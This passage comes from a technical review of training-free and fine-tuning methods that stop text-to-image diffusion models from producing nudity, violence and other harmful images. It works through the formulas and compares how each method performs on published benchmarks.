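The evidence on Stable Diffusion is thin, and none of it concerns harm. Koulischer and colleagues wrote five prompts, such as one for a British breakfast, and tried each with a related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). They compared guided and unguided pictures by CLIP similarity. A good method should change the picture for the related phrase and leave it unchanged for the unrelated one. The gap between the two similarities averaged 0.052 with their method and 0.007 with ordinary negative prompts. No detector checked whether the unwanted items were gone, and the researchers tuned the settings for each prompt. The experiment supports the claim that the method interferes less than ordinary negative prompts, but it does not show how much nudity or gore the method would prevent.

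### Directions from paired descriptions

A generator's representation of a phrase such as "violence" includes everything the generator associates with the word. Comparing an unsafe description with a similar safe one isolates the harm more precisely. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) obtain a direction this way from a language model and transfer it to image generators.

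They feed 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe version, to a language model such as Llama 3.1. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement at night, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse in the same place. For each prompt, they average the model's last-layer activations (the numbers that layer computes for each word) into one list. They then subtract each unsafe prompt's list from that of its safe counterpart. The mean of the 1,000 differences is the safety direction.

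The image generator's text encoder represents text differently from the network that supplied the safety direction, so Poppi and colleagues pass 27,000 harmless texts through both and fit a map from that network's activations to the encoder's. They send the safety direction through this map, rescale it to a suitable length, and add α times the result to the encoding of every word in the user's prompt. None of this setup requires the generator to process unsafe text.

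The experiments varied α from −1 to 7 on three generators and from −1 to 4 on Z-Image-Turbo, which was more sensitive to α. As α grew, unsafe output fell, but images also matched harmless prompts less closely. This decline was mild on Flux1-Schnell and steep on Z-Image-Turbo. The table gives the share of I2P images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged, at α = 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and α = 5 for the others.

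| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Names of six harm categories | 14.9% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 28.3% |
| From unsafe pairs in the generator's own encoder | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| From Llama, regularised linear map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
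| From Llama, orthogonal map | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The Flux results are the most convincing because a random direction barely helped, while the direction from Llama removed most of the flagged images. On Flux1-Schnell, the orthogonal map, which rotates directions without stretching them, preserved fidelity as well as the generator's own direction did.

On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, steering in a random direction removed more than 40% of the flagged images, so some of the gain on these generators may come simply from disturbing the prompt. When Z-Image-Turbo's flagged rate fell to 0.2%, its FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5, which means the pictures had changed a great deal. The linear map gives a fairer impression of steering on this generator, with 10.5% flagged and an FID of 42.2, though even the random direction raised the FID to 45.8.

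Facchiano and colleagues also contrast safe and unsafe text, but they recompute the direction at every denoising step. Their method, Steering Fields, works on flow models such as FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which predict a velocity (how the latent should move next) instead of noise. They average the embeddings of 50 "nude" and "clothed" prompts to represent the concept to avoid and the concept to approach. At each step the generator predicts a velocity for the user's prompt, v_prompt, one for the clothed average, v_safe, and one for the nude average, v_harm. The method then chooses the velocity v that minimises

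‖v − v_prompt‖² + a × ‖v − v_safe‖² − b × ‖v − v_harm‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

v = (v_prompt + a × v_safe − b × v_harm) / (1 + a − b)

This requires 1 + a − b to be positive. Suppose the prompt gives 0.30 for one number in the latent, where the clothed average is 0.10 and the nude average is 0.34. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the result is (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.17) / 1.5 = 0.153.

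Facchiano and colleagues update their correction at every step, which they present as their advance over fixed directions like the one from Llama. Negative prompts and SLD already do this, so the main addition over those methods is the pull towards a safe alternative, which steers the generator to draw clothes where it would have drawn bare skin.

The tests used 64 random seeds and two prompt sets: Ring-a-Bell, with 79 unsafe prompts, and P4D, with 151 prompts crafted to get past safety measures. On FLUX1, NudeNet's detection rate for Ring-a-Bell fell from 70.7% to 37.3% (95% confidence interval ±2.0), compared with 41.9% (±2.7) for ESD. These intervals just overlap. The lead is clearer on P4D, where the rate fell from 55.7% to 24.4% (±1.5), compared with 31.0% (±2.4) for ESD. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rate fell from 47.3% to 29.0% for Ring-a-Bell and from 44.3% to 23.4% for P4D.

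Images matched harmless COCO captions as well as those from the unmodified generators, as measured by caption-match scores. The intervals are useful, but they reflect variation between seeds and give little indication of how the method would do on other prompts. The safety tests also cover only nudity, and more than a third of the Ring-a-Bell images from FLUX1 still triggered the detector.

### Hard cases for a written description

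Negative prompts let developers avoid writing negations, but users may still write them. Asking for a beach scene "without nudity" can pull the picture towards nudity, just as "without a mustache" produces a mustache. SLD or ESD may counteract the pull, but neither corrects how the encoder handles the negation. Anchor phrases used as a reward could have the same problem if a safe phrase contains words like "no nudity".

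Artistic nudity shows how little context a phrase provides. Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD's weak setting may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in oil paintings. The medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones added something closer to a dress. They suggest that an adult artist could use a weak setting and a child a strong one. But the same setting applies to all 20 items in the phrase, so an artist who weakens it to allow nudes also allows more gore. The weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries.

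Medical pictures pose a similar difficulty. An anatomical drawing or a surgical scene contains nudity, blood or bodily fluids, all of which are on SLD's list. The formula does not account for the picture's purpose, so SLD would probably alter such images unless the user edited the phrase. Users have no such choice with ESD-u after training, because it weakens nudity for every prompt.

Some harms have no convenient name. A picture can demean someone by combining objects that are harmless separately, and a list of words can't easily describe every such combination. In a milder example, Facchiano and colleagues report that their method only partly suppresses images for prompts that describe intimacy without explicit nudity. Longer lists may help, although items in one phrase can conflict. Paired prompts are more promising because a writer can show the difference between two scenes without naming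 it, though the writer still has to think of the harmful scenes. On Flux1-Schnell, the direction from pairs in the generator's own encoder left 8.5% of images flagged, compared with 14.9% for the direction from category names.

A generator can also link a phrase to something people wouldn't, as Stable Diffusion links "japanese body" to nudity. SLD handled this fairly well because it compares predictions instead of searching the prompt for forbidden words. With the strong setting, the share of nude images for Japan fell from over 75% to 12%, close to the 9.25% average across the 50 countries. Some bias remained, as countries with more nude images before SLD still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

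The same mismatch can affect the harm phrase itself. Schramowski and colleagues caution that what a generator associates with inappropriateness may reflect the social groups represented in its training data. These associations also vary between generators. Compared with no steering, steering with the names of the six harm categories halved the share of flagged images on Flux1-Schnell but slightly raised it on Qwen-Image. A developer who moves a harm phrase to a new generator therefore has to measure its effect again.

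## Harm scored on the unfinished image: guidance from detectors, vision-language models and example images

A harm phrase is only as effective as the generator's associations with it. A detector or vision-language model can assess the image itself, regardless of the prompt's wording. But these models are designed for clean images, and midway through generation there is only a noisy latent. Researchers therefore estimate the finished image during sampling, score the estimate for harm and use the result to correct the next step, without changing the generator's parameters.

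### Estimating the clean image

A noisy latent mixes the clean latent z₀ with noise ε, in proportions α_t and σ_t that the developer knows for every time step:

z_t = α_t × z₀ + σ_t × ε

The denoiser predicts ε, so rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t × ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / α_t

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.70, with α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.50. The estimate ẑ₀ for that number is (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.50) / 0.6 = 0.50. The autoencoder's decoder turns the full ẑ₀ into an image that an outside model can score. For flow models, the estimate is ẑ₀ = z_t − t × v, where v is the predicted velocity and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise).

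The computer can then work backwards through the outside model, the decoder and the denoiser to find the gradient of the score, the small change to the latent or text embedding that would alter the score fastest.

Early estimates are blurred because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy latent, and the denoiser's best guess is their average. A detector's score for this average picture can differ from its average score for the possible pictures. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) show in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the gap is at most L × m, where L measures how steeply the score can change as the picture changes, and m is the average distance between the possible pictures and their mean. As the noise disappears, m shrinks and the score becomes more reliable.

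By then, however, a correction has little effect. Changing the predicted noise by 0.1 changes ẑ₀ by 0.1 × σ_t / α_t, and the network's errors are scaled by the same ratio. Near the start, with α_t = 0.1 and σ_t = 0.995, the change is almost 1. Near the end, with α_t = 0.99 and σ_t = 0.14, it is 0.014.

There seems to be a useful period in between. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) found that a celebrity's face was already recognisable in the estimate at step 10 of 50. Early in the process, CLIP and a vision-language model also gave unsafe prompts clearly higher nudity scores than safe ones.

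### Correcting the text embedding

Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), by Na and colleagues, corrects the prompt's embedding, while the ordinary denoising step updates the latent. The developer supplies a safety function g, which is higher for safer images. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. If NudeNet detects exposed breasts with a confidence of 0.7 and exposed genitalia with 0.4, g is −1.1 and the harm score is 1.1. For violence, g is minus the CLIP score between the image and the phrase "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror".

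At each step the computer estimates the clean image and scores it. If the harm score is below a threshold τ, denoising continues as usual. Otherwise the computer updates the embedding c and uses the new one for the denoising step:

c ← c + ρ × ∇_c g(ẑ₀)

Here ∇_c is the gradient with respect to c, and ρ sets the size of the correction. Corrections accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's updated embedding. Na and colleagues apply them only in the middle of the process, for example from step 5 to step 45 of 50.

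Their theoretical result describes how changing the embedding affects the latent. Let q(z_t | c) be the probability of a noisy latent given the embedding. Then

∇_z log q(z_t | c + ρ∇_c g) = ∇_z log q(z_t | c) + ρ × ∇_z [∇_c g · ∇_c log q(z_t | c)] + O(ρ²)

The left side is the direction the denoiser moves the latent after the correction, and the first term on the right is the direction without it. The second term steers towards latents that become more probable when the embedding moves towards safety. Na and colleagues conclude that STG balances safety against what the generator would otherwise draw.

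The proof is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it assumes that log q varies smoothly with the embedding and that ρ is small enough to ignore the O(ρ²) remainder. The theorem uses the expected safety of the finished image, whereas the algorithm uses the score of the estimated image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is safe; for example, the gradient won't remove gore that the detector misses.

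A developer could add the gradient to the latent instead, but Na and colleagues derive that version from two stronger assumptions. The first, that safety depends only on the finished image, is reasonable. The second is that g is proportional to the probability that an image is safe, and a detector may rank images correctly without meeting this condition. In a two-dimensional toy example, Na and colleagues replaced a correct safety function with one that gave the same ranking but had a different shape. Guidance on the latent then drifted away from the true safe distribution, while STG was more robust. On harmless COCO captions with Stable Diffusion v1.4, the latent version worsened the FID from 23.22 to 26.90, while STG improved it to 22.00.

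The nudity tests on the same generator used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. NudeNet flagged 92% of the unmodified generator's images, 21% with a light STG setting and 8% with a heavier one. It flagged 24% with SLD and 64% with SAFREE, a method that shifts a prompt's embedding away from those of unsafe words. STG also changed the images less than SLD and SAFREE did. On a scale where 1 means two images look identical, images made with STG scored 0.90 and 0.84 against the originals, while those made with SLD scored 0.65 and those made with SAFREE scored 0.73.

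STG's main drawback is the extra computing it needs. A batch of four images took 15.8 seconds without STG, 23.9 with the light setting and 50.8 with the heavier one, and memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Half-precision arithmetic cut the memory to 23 gigabytes and the heavier setting's time to 35 seconds. Na and colleagues label these settings by the threshold τ. A higher threshold should mean fewer corrections, but both time and safety rise with the labelled value, so the label probably refers to the share of steps at which STG may act.

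STG also works with newer generators. At its strongest reported settings, STG raised the share of safe images on violent Ring-A-Bell prompts from 4% to 77% for SDXL and from 11% to 70% for FLUX, as classified by GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model.

### Correcting the latent

Tan and colleagues apply the gradient to the latent itself. Their Modular Energy Steering borrows a device from physics, where states with higher energy are less probable. They define the energy of an image as E(x) = log p(harm | x) and aim to sample from

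p_safe(x) ∝ p(x | c) × exp(−λ × E(x))

This is the same as dividing p(x | c) by p(harm | x)^λ. Koulischer and colleagues criticised this division in negative prompts because it keeps changing an image after it is already safe.

The algorithm behaves better than this formula suggests. At each step, the computer first denoises the latent as usual, estimates the clean image from the result and obtains a score ℓ from the outside model. It converts ℓ into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), which serves as the harm score. If p is 0.5 or less, the latent stays as it is. If p is higher, the computer adds fresh noise to the latent and then applies the correction:

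z ← z − λ × p × ∇_z ℓ

Tan and colleagues set λ to 10. Because −p × ∇ℓ is the gradient of log(1 − p), this update weights pictures by (1 − p)^λ. With λ = 1, this is the same weighting that Koulischer and colleagues use in Dynamic Negative Guidance to avoid unnecessary guidance. The cut-off at 0.5 stops the correction for pictures that look safe. This cut-off is a fixed rule, but a developer could also train a policy to decide when to intervene.

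The score ℓ can come from CLIP. The developer lists M unwanted phrases and N ordinary ones, and the computer compares each with the estimated image:

ℓ = log[(1/M) × Σ exp(cos(x, y_m⁺) / T)] − log[(1/N) × Σ exp(cos(x, y_n⁻) / T)]

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the embeddings of the unwanted and ordinary phrases, and T is a temperature that CLIP learned in training. For nudity, Tan and colleagues used 17 unwanted words, such as "Pornography" and "Lustful". Their ordinary phrases were the 100 class names of a standard image dataset, such as "apple" and "bed". Because of the exponential, one close match can dominate. Suppose that T is 0.01, three unwanted words have similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, and two ordinary words have 0.22 and 0.18. The two logarithms are about 23.9 and 21.3, so ℓ is 2.6 and p is 0.93, although the highest unwanted similarity is only 0.03 above the highest ordinary one.

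The score can instead come from a vision-language model. Tan and colleagues gave InternVL2-8B, an openly available model, the estimated image and the question "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" The model must reply with one word, and ℓ is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, ℓ is log 4 = 1.39 and p is 0.8. The developer can change what counts as harmful by rewriting the question.

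The tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4 used four sets of prompts that attackers had designed to produce nudity. The percentages are the share of images that NudeNet flagged.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID on COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 | 4.01 |
| SAFREE | 40.4% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 25.4% | 23.51 | 5.32 |
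| Steering with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 | 6.70 |
| Steering with InternVL2 | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 | 10.32 |

Steering helps most on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which produce nudity without mentioning it. SAFREE, which corrects the text, still leaves more than half of those images unsafe.

The exact figures for CLIP are less certain. Tan and colleagues reported 10.1% on Ring-A-Bell and 21.8% on UnlearnDiffAtk in their main results, but 2.5% and 7.7% for the same CLIP model when they compared models of different sizes. They don't explain the difference. The figures for InternVL2-8B agree better. Each prompt produced only one image, so chance may also have affected the results.

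Larger outside models weren't consistently better. The 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 left more unsafe images than the 2-billion version on all four sets. With the smallest version (1 billion), FID on harmless captions was nearly twice as high as with the others, probably because it often misclassified harmless pictures as sexual.

Fidelity also fell on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering with CLIP cut the flagged share of MMA-Diffusion images from 63.9% to 13.7% but raised the FID from 29.04 to 56.26. The FID almost doubled, so Tan and colleagues' description of this as slight degradation is hard to accept. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the FID rose from 25.60 to 35.28.

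### Steering away from example images

When nobody has named a harm or trained a classifier to find it, text descriptions and detectors are of little use. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) let the developer supply examples of unwanted images instead.

Their method starts from the fact that the clean estimate is an average. Let D be the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy latent, D_safe the average of the safe ones and D_unsafe the average of the unsafe ones. If π is the probability that the clean image is unsafe, then

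D = (1 − π) × D_safe + π × D_unsafe

Solving for D_safe gives the relation between the safe denoiser and the ordinary one:

D_safe = D + β × (D − D_unsafe), where β = π / (1 − π)

For example, if π is 0.25, D is 0.5 and D_unsafe is 0.8, then β is 1/3 and D_safe is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The correction grows as the picture becomes more likely to be unsafe. The same ratio controls the strength of Dynamic Negative Guidance.

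The relation is exact, but a developer knows neither D_unsafe nor β. Kim and colleagues estimate D_unsafe as a weighted average of the unsafe example images, giving more weight to those closer to the current latent. Calculating β exactly would require comparing the latent with every safe image in the training data, possibly billions. They replace β with the latent's average closeness to the unsafe examples, multiplied by a constant η. If two examples have closeness values of 0.6 and 0.2, they contribute 75% and 25% of the weighted average. Their mean closeness is 0.4, so with η = 0.33 the value used for β is about 0.13.

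For nudity, Kim and colleagues apply the correction only in roughly the first fifth of the generation process. An average of example images contains no useful detail, and they found that subtracting it late damaged the picture. When they combine the method with SAFREE or SLD, they also turn the correction off whenever the closeness falls below a threshold.

The method doesn't require a gradient, so it adds little computation. With 515 examples, the time per image on Stable Diffusion v1.4 rose from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds. Kim and colleagues generated these examples from I2P prompts and selected them with NudeNet, which they also used to test the results.

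On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the method alone reduced the share of images flagged from 96.2% to 63.3%. SAFREE alone reduced it to 60.1%, and the two together reduced it to 46.9%. Because the combination did better than either alone, text and example images seem to catch partly different cases.

Results were mixed across a wider range of harms. On CoPro, a large set of prompts covering the same seven categories as I2P, adding the method to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image, as measured by Q16, only from 0.153 to 0.144. It slightly raised the probability for illegal activity and shocking content. The method used 3,000 example images drawn from all seven categories, which may have been too varied to guide it well on any one of them.

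Kim and colleagues also show that example images can remove a style the prompt doesn't mention. Given a prompt for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion imitated Munch's *The Scream*. Using four versions of the painting as unwanted examples removed the style but kept Barbie.

Steering away from examples can also remove too much. Kim and colleagues tested this with photographs of chihuahuas as the unwanted examples, on a generator that draws 1,000 kinds of object. A classifier no longer recognised any chihuahuas in the output, but its accuracy on the other 999 classes also fell from 76% to 14%. The correction was applied over a much longer part of the process than in the nudity tests. The result may therefore not carry over to those tests, but it is a serious warning about the choice of settings.

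### Changing only the prompt

All three methods need access to the generator's internal calculations, which closed commercial services don't provide. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt and uses only the finished images, so it doesn't need this access.

DiSCO leaves an image alone unless a detector flags it. For a flagged image, Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, proposes words to add to the end of the prompt. The system generates an image for each candidate prompt, and DiSCO compares it in CLIP's embedding space with safe and unsafe reference images:

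J = (1 − λ) × (mean similarity to safe images) − λ × (mean similarity to unsafe images)

With the default λ = 0.5, mean similarities of 0.70 and 0.60 give J = 0.05. The search keeps the four best candidates, extends each with four possible continuations and repeats this until the suffix is 12 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

The reference images are 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the system itself, and at least three people had to agree on each label. DiSCO therefore needs new human labels, but only for 50 single images, far fewer than a reward model requires.

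The search is slow because it generates 180 draft images for each flagged prompt. Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by using only four denoising steps per draft, but that still adds up to 720 steps, compared with around 50 for an ordinary image. A closed service may not let users choose the number of steps, in which case each draft would take as many steps as a finished image.

Averaged over four sets of attack prompts, DiSCO lowered the share of images flagged on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 67.1% to 46.2%. When ESD already protected the generator, DiSCO lowered the share from 11.7% to 4.8%, so it may be more useful combined with another method than alone.

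Adding a random suffix to each prompt achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement that the full search did. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 340 prompts whose first image NudeNet had flagged. Random suffixes reduced the flagged share from 100% to 73.2%, and the full search reduced it to 63.1%. Some of the improvement may be luck, because a second image from the same prompt could be safe by chance. The comparison doesn't include a second image from the unchanged prompts.

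Zhang and colleagues also note that the suffix found by the search sometimes adds Minions, the cartoon characters, which makes the image safe but isn't what the user asked for.

### What each method needs and achieves

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The value before each arrow is for the unmodified generator. Caption match is the average CLIP similarity between images and harmless COCO captions, multiplied by 100.

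| Method | What the developer supplies | Computing per image | Flagged on Ring-A-Bell | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG, heavier setting | A detector, or a phrase for CLIP | 3.2 times the usual time | 92% → 8% | 31.96 → 31.14 |
| Modular Energy Steering, CLIP | Lists of unwanted and ordinary words | 1.7 times | 74.7% → 10.1% | 31.48 → 31.48 |
| Modular Energy Steering, InternVL2 | A yes-or-no question | 2.6 times | 74.7% → 1.3% | 31.48 → 31.18 |
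| Safe denoiser with SAFREE | 515 unsafe images and a list of unsafe words | 1.3 times | 79.7% → 12.7% | 31.38 → 30.66 |
| DiSCO | 50 labelled images and a detector | 180 extra drafts if flagged | 89.5% → 73.7% | 26.5 → 25.1 |

The Ring-A-Bell results can't be used to rank the methods because the test set-ups differed. Na and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used 95 prompts, while the others used 79. Results varied widely even for the same method. SAFREE left 64% of images flagged in Na and colleagues' tests, 27.8% in Kim and colleagues' and 8.8% in Tan and colleagues'.

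MMA-Diffusion allows a fairer comparison of Modular Energy Steering and the safe denoiser. Kim and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both used 1,000 of its prompts and got similar results for SAFREE, at 60.1% and 59.0%. Modular Energy Steering left 11.5% to 15.5% of the images flagged, compared with 46.9% for the safe denoiser combined with SAFREE. For nudity, at least, a gradient from a model that recognises the content seems to be worth the extra computing time. The safe denoiser makes more sense when computing time is scarce or when the harm is easier to show with example images than to describe in words.

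### Lower scores without safer pictures

Guidance follows the gradient toward whatever change lowers the harm score fastest, which may not be putting clothes on a body. Image classifiers are vulnerable to faint patterns that people barely notice but that change their output, so guidance could add such a pattern and leave the nudity in place.

The risk is greatest when the correction acts directly on the latent. Tan and colleagues report that their method sometimes adds fine-grained texture to steered images. They suspect that the latent leaves the path the generator would normally follow, and they suggest adding constraints in future work to prevent this. One would expect this kind of side effect if the gradient were fooling the outside model, but the texture doesn't prove that it is.

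The strongest evidence for the method comes from steering with one model and testing with another. A pattern that misleads CLIP or InternVL2 won't necessarily mislead NudeNet, so the large drop in NudeNet's detections is good evidence that much of the nudity has gone. The FID results don't add to this evidence, because they come from harmless captions, for which the method rarely has to intervene.

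Na and colleagues' method, STG, changes only the text embedding. The generator still draws the whole picture, so planting a fine pattern is harder, though still possible because the corrected embedding needn't correspond to any real phrase. In their nudity tests, NudeNet both steered and scored the images, so they repeated the evaluation with a separate classifier from the company Falconsai. STG still removed more nudity than the other methods at a similar level of change to the picture. For violence, they steered with CLIP and scored with GPT-4o, whose results correlated strongly with Q16's (0.943).

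The second classifier matters because high similarity to the original picture is ambiguous. A score of 0.90 could mean that STG covered the body and changed nothing else, or that it changed very little and NudeNet missed the nudity. The Falconsai results make the first explanation more likely. Neither Na and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report asking people to check the steered images, which would be the most direct test.

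The safe denoiser and DiSCO avoid this problem because neither follows a detector's gradient. However, the safe denoiser can miss a harmful picture that looks unlike its examples, and DiSCO can choose a suffix whose image resembles the safe references overall but still contains some nudity.

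## Machine-made pairs of safe and unsafe images

Training on pairs of safe and unsafe images changes the generator's parameters, so unlike most guidance it doesn't slow down image generation. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss doesn't depend on who chose the preferred image in each pair, so software can make the pairs and label the safe image as preferred without a human annotator.

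### The preference loss and β

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, derive the loss from the same model of choice that HPSv2 uses. If r is an image's reward, the safe image x⁺ beats the unsafe image x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Training should raise the reward without moving the generator p_θ too far from the original, p_ref:

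maximise E[r(x)] − β × KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new generator's output distribution has moved from the old one, and β is the price of moving. The solution is p_θ(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β × log(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x)) + β × log Z

The Z term cancels in the difference r(x⁺) − r(x⁻), so no separate reward model is necessary. An image has a high reward if the trained generator makes it more probable than the original generator did.

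A diffusion model can't compute p_θ(x) directly, because many denoising paths lead to the same image. The diffusion version of DPO uses denoising errors instead. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give it as

L = −E[log σ(−β × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))]

Δ = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(z_t, c)‖²

Training adds noise to both images, and a trained copy and a frozen copy of the generator each predict that noise. Δ is the trained copy's prediction error minus the frozen copy's, written Δ⁺ for the safe image and Δ⁻ for the unsafe one. The loss falls when the trained copy gets better at denoising the safe image or worse at denoising the unsafe one.

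At the start the two copies are identical, so both Δs are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose that after some training Δ⁺ is −0.001 and Δ⁻ is 0.003. With β = 500, the loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13, and this pair affects the parameter updates about a quarter as strongly as it did at the start. With β = 100, it would still have 80% of its starting effect. With a larger β, the loss therefore reaches a given level after a smaller change, which keeps the generator closer to the original.

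The loss depends only on the difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. Values of 0.010 and 0.014 give the same loss as −0.001 and 0.003, although in the first case the generator has become worse at drawing both images. Developers therefore often add a term to the loss to protect fidelity.

### AlignGuard

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this loss to a wide range of harms in *AlignGuard*, first released as SafetyDPO in December 2024. The method starts from 723 harmful concepts, such as "blood" and "bully", in the same seven categories as I2P. For each concept, the language model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct writes captions of up to 15 words, under instructions to make them offensive, violent or sexual. It then rewrites each caption to remove the harm, and the generator draws both versions. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

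Each pair of images enters the loss twice. The first term treats the safe image as the better response to the unsafe prompt, which trains the generator to leave out the harmful part of a request. Alone, this term would also reward the generator for ignoring prompts, so the second term repeats the comparison under the safe prompt, which the safe image matches. Without the second term, the inappropriate rate on the test prompts was 16% instead of 7%, and the caption match on harmless prompts fell from 32.32 to 30.78.

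Liu and colleagues also tried using images that resemble a refusal as winners. Using a black image left 21% of outputs flagged, and using the unsafe image with a warning sign over it left 16%. The warning sign did slightly better than the safe twin on FID and caption match, so the twin's advantage is in safety.

Results worsened as the number of concepts grew, so Liu and colleagues trained a separate safety expert for each category. Each expert is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra parameters added to the frozen generator. Running seven experts at once would slow generation or make them interfere with one another, so a procedure called Co-Merge combines them into one. It runs 100 unsafe prompts through the generator with each expert and records, for every neuron, which expert responds most strongly to each prompt. The merged LoRA takes each neuron's parameters from the expert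 that responds most strongly to the largest number of prompts. For example, if the violence expert responds most strongly to 40 prompts at one neuron and no other expert does so for more than 20, that neuron's parameters come from the violence expert.

The table shows the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged on the test prompts, using Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Category | Unmodified | Expert for that category | One LoRA trained on everything | Merged experts |
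|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 49% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Harassment | 48% | 16% | 21% | 6% |
| Violence | 54% | 16% | 22% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 59% | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| Sexual content | 54% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Shocking images | 52% | 19% | 21% | 8% |
| Illegal activity | 44% | 12% | 18% | 4% |

The experts aren't very specialised. The hate expert left 11% of sexual images flagged, compared with 16% for the sexual-content expert, and it also did better than the self-harm expert on self-harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. It's also possible that every expert learned what the safe images have in common across all categories, such as a cheerful mood.

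On I2P, which was not used in training, AlignGuard cut the share of flagged images from 36% to 11%, compared with 19% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 25% for ESD-u. The comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard, because the other two methods were given only the seven category names. When ESD-u was set to erase all 723 concepts, it reached 18%, but its FID rose from about 73 to 117, which means its images had largely broken down. AlignGuard's FID rose only from 69.77 to 70.96, though it rose more on the larger generator SDXL, from 68.90 to 75.20.

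The evidence that more data helps is weaker. The share of images flagged was 10% after training on a tenth of the pairs, 17% after training on half, and 7% after training on all of them.

### Pairs that differ only in the unsafe part

Rewriting a prompt to remove harmful content often changes unrelated parts of the image too, as Park and colleagues found when they replaced the unsafe words in prompts. If the two images differ in both the nudity and the forest behind the person, the loss can't isolate the nudity. Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), instead makes the safe image by editing the unsafe one with SDEdit.

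The generator first draws an image for an unsafe word such as "naked". The computer adds noise to that image only up to an intermediate level, so the image keeps its layout. To make the safe version, the generator then removes the noise with the unsafe word as a negative prompt and, if the word has a suitable opposite, such as "dressed" for "naked", with that opposite as the prompt.

DUO trains a LoRA on these pairs but leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the edit depends as little as possible on the words of a prompt. Erasing the word "nudity" leaves "naked", "erotic" and every indirect phrase, whereas Park and colleagues want to remove the visual content itself. They also found that the KL penalty didn't preserve enough of the generator's abilities. They added a term that compares the trained and frozen copies on pure noise z_T:

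L_prior = ‖ε_ref(z_T) − ε_θ(z_T)‖²

At that noise level nothing of the unsafe image remains, so the term shouldn't interfere with forgetting it. At low β, images for harmless captions became unrecognisable without this term.

Because of a misprint, the full loss in their paper adds the frozen copy's error on the unsafe image, whereas the derivation subtracts it. With errors of 0.1 and β = 500, the printed loss would start at almost zero, and the model would barely begin to learn.

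On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DUO blocked nudity for nearly 90% of attack prompts, while FID rose only from 13.52 to at most 13.65. One of the attacks, Concept Inversion, uses the generator's parameters to learn a made-up word that stands for unsafe images. Under this attack, DUO produced corrupted images rather than safe ones. For violence, Park and colleagues trained separate LoRAs for blood, suffering, guns and horror and merged them, but violent images still got through more often than nude ones. They also warn that the method may affect harmless things that look very similar to the unsafe content.

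Patel and colleagues retested the losses from DUO and AlignGuard on generators retrained to finish an image in two to eight steps. Some of these generators calculate the clean image differently, so an error in predicted noise no longer corresponds to an error in the image. They replaced the noise error with the difference between the clean images predicted at two neighbouring noise levels. They trained every method on the same SDEdit pairs.

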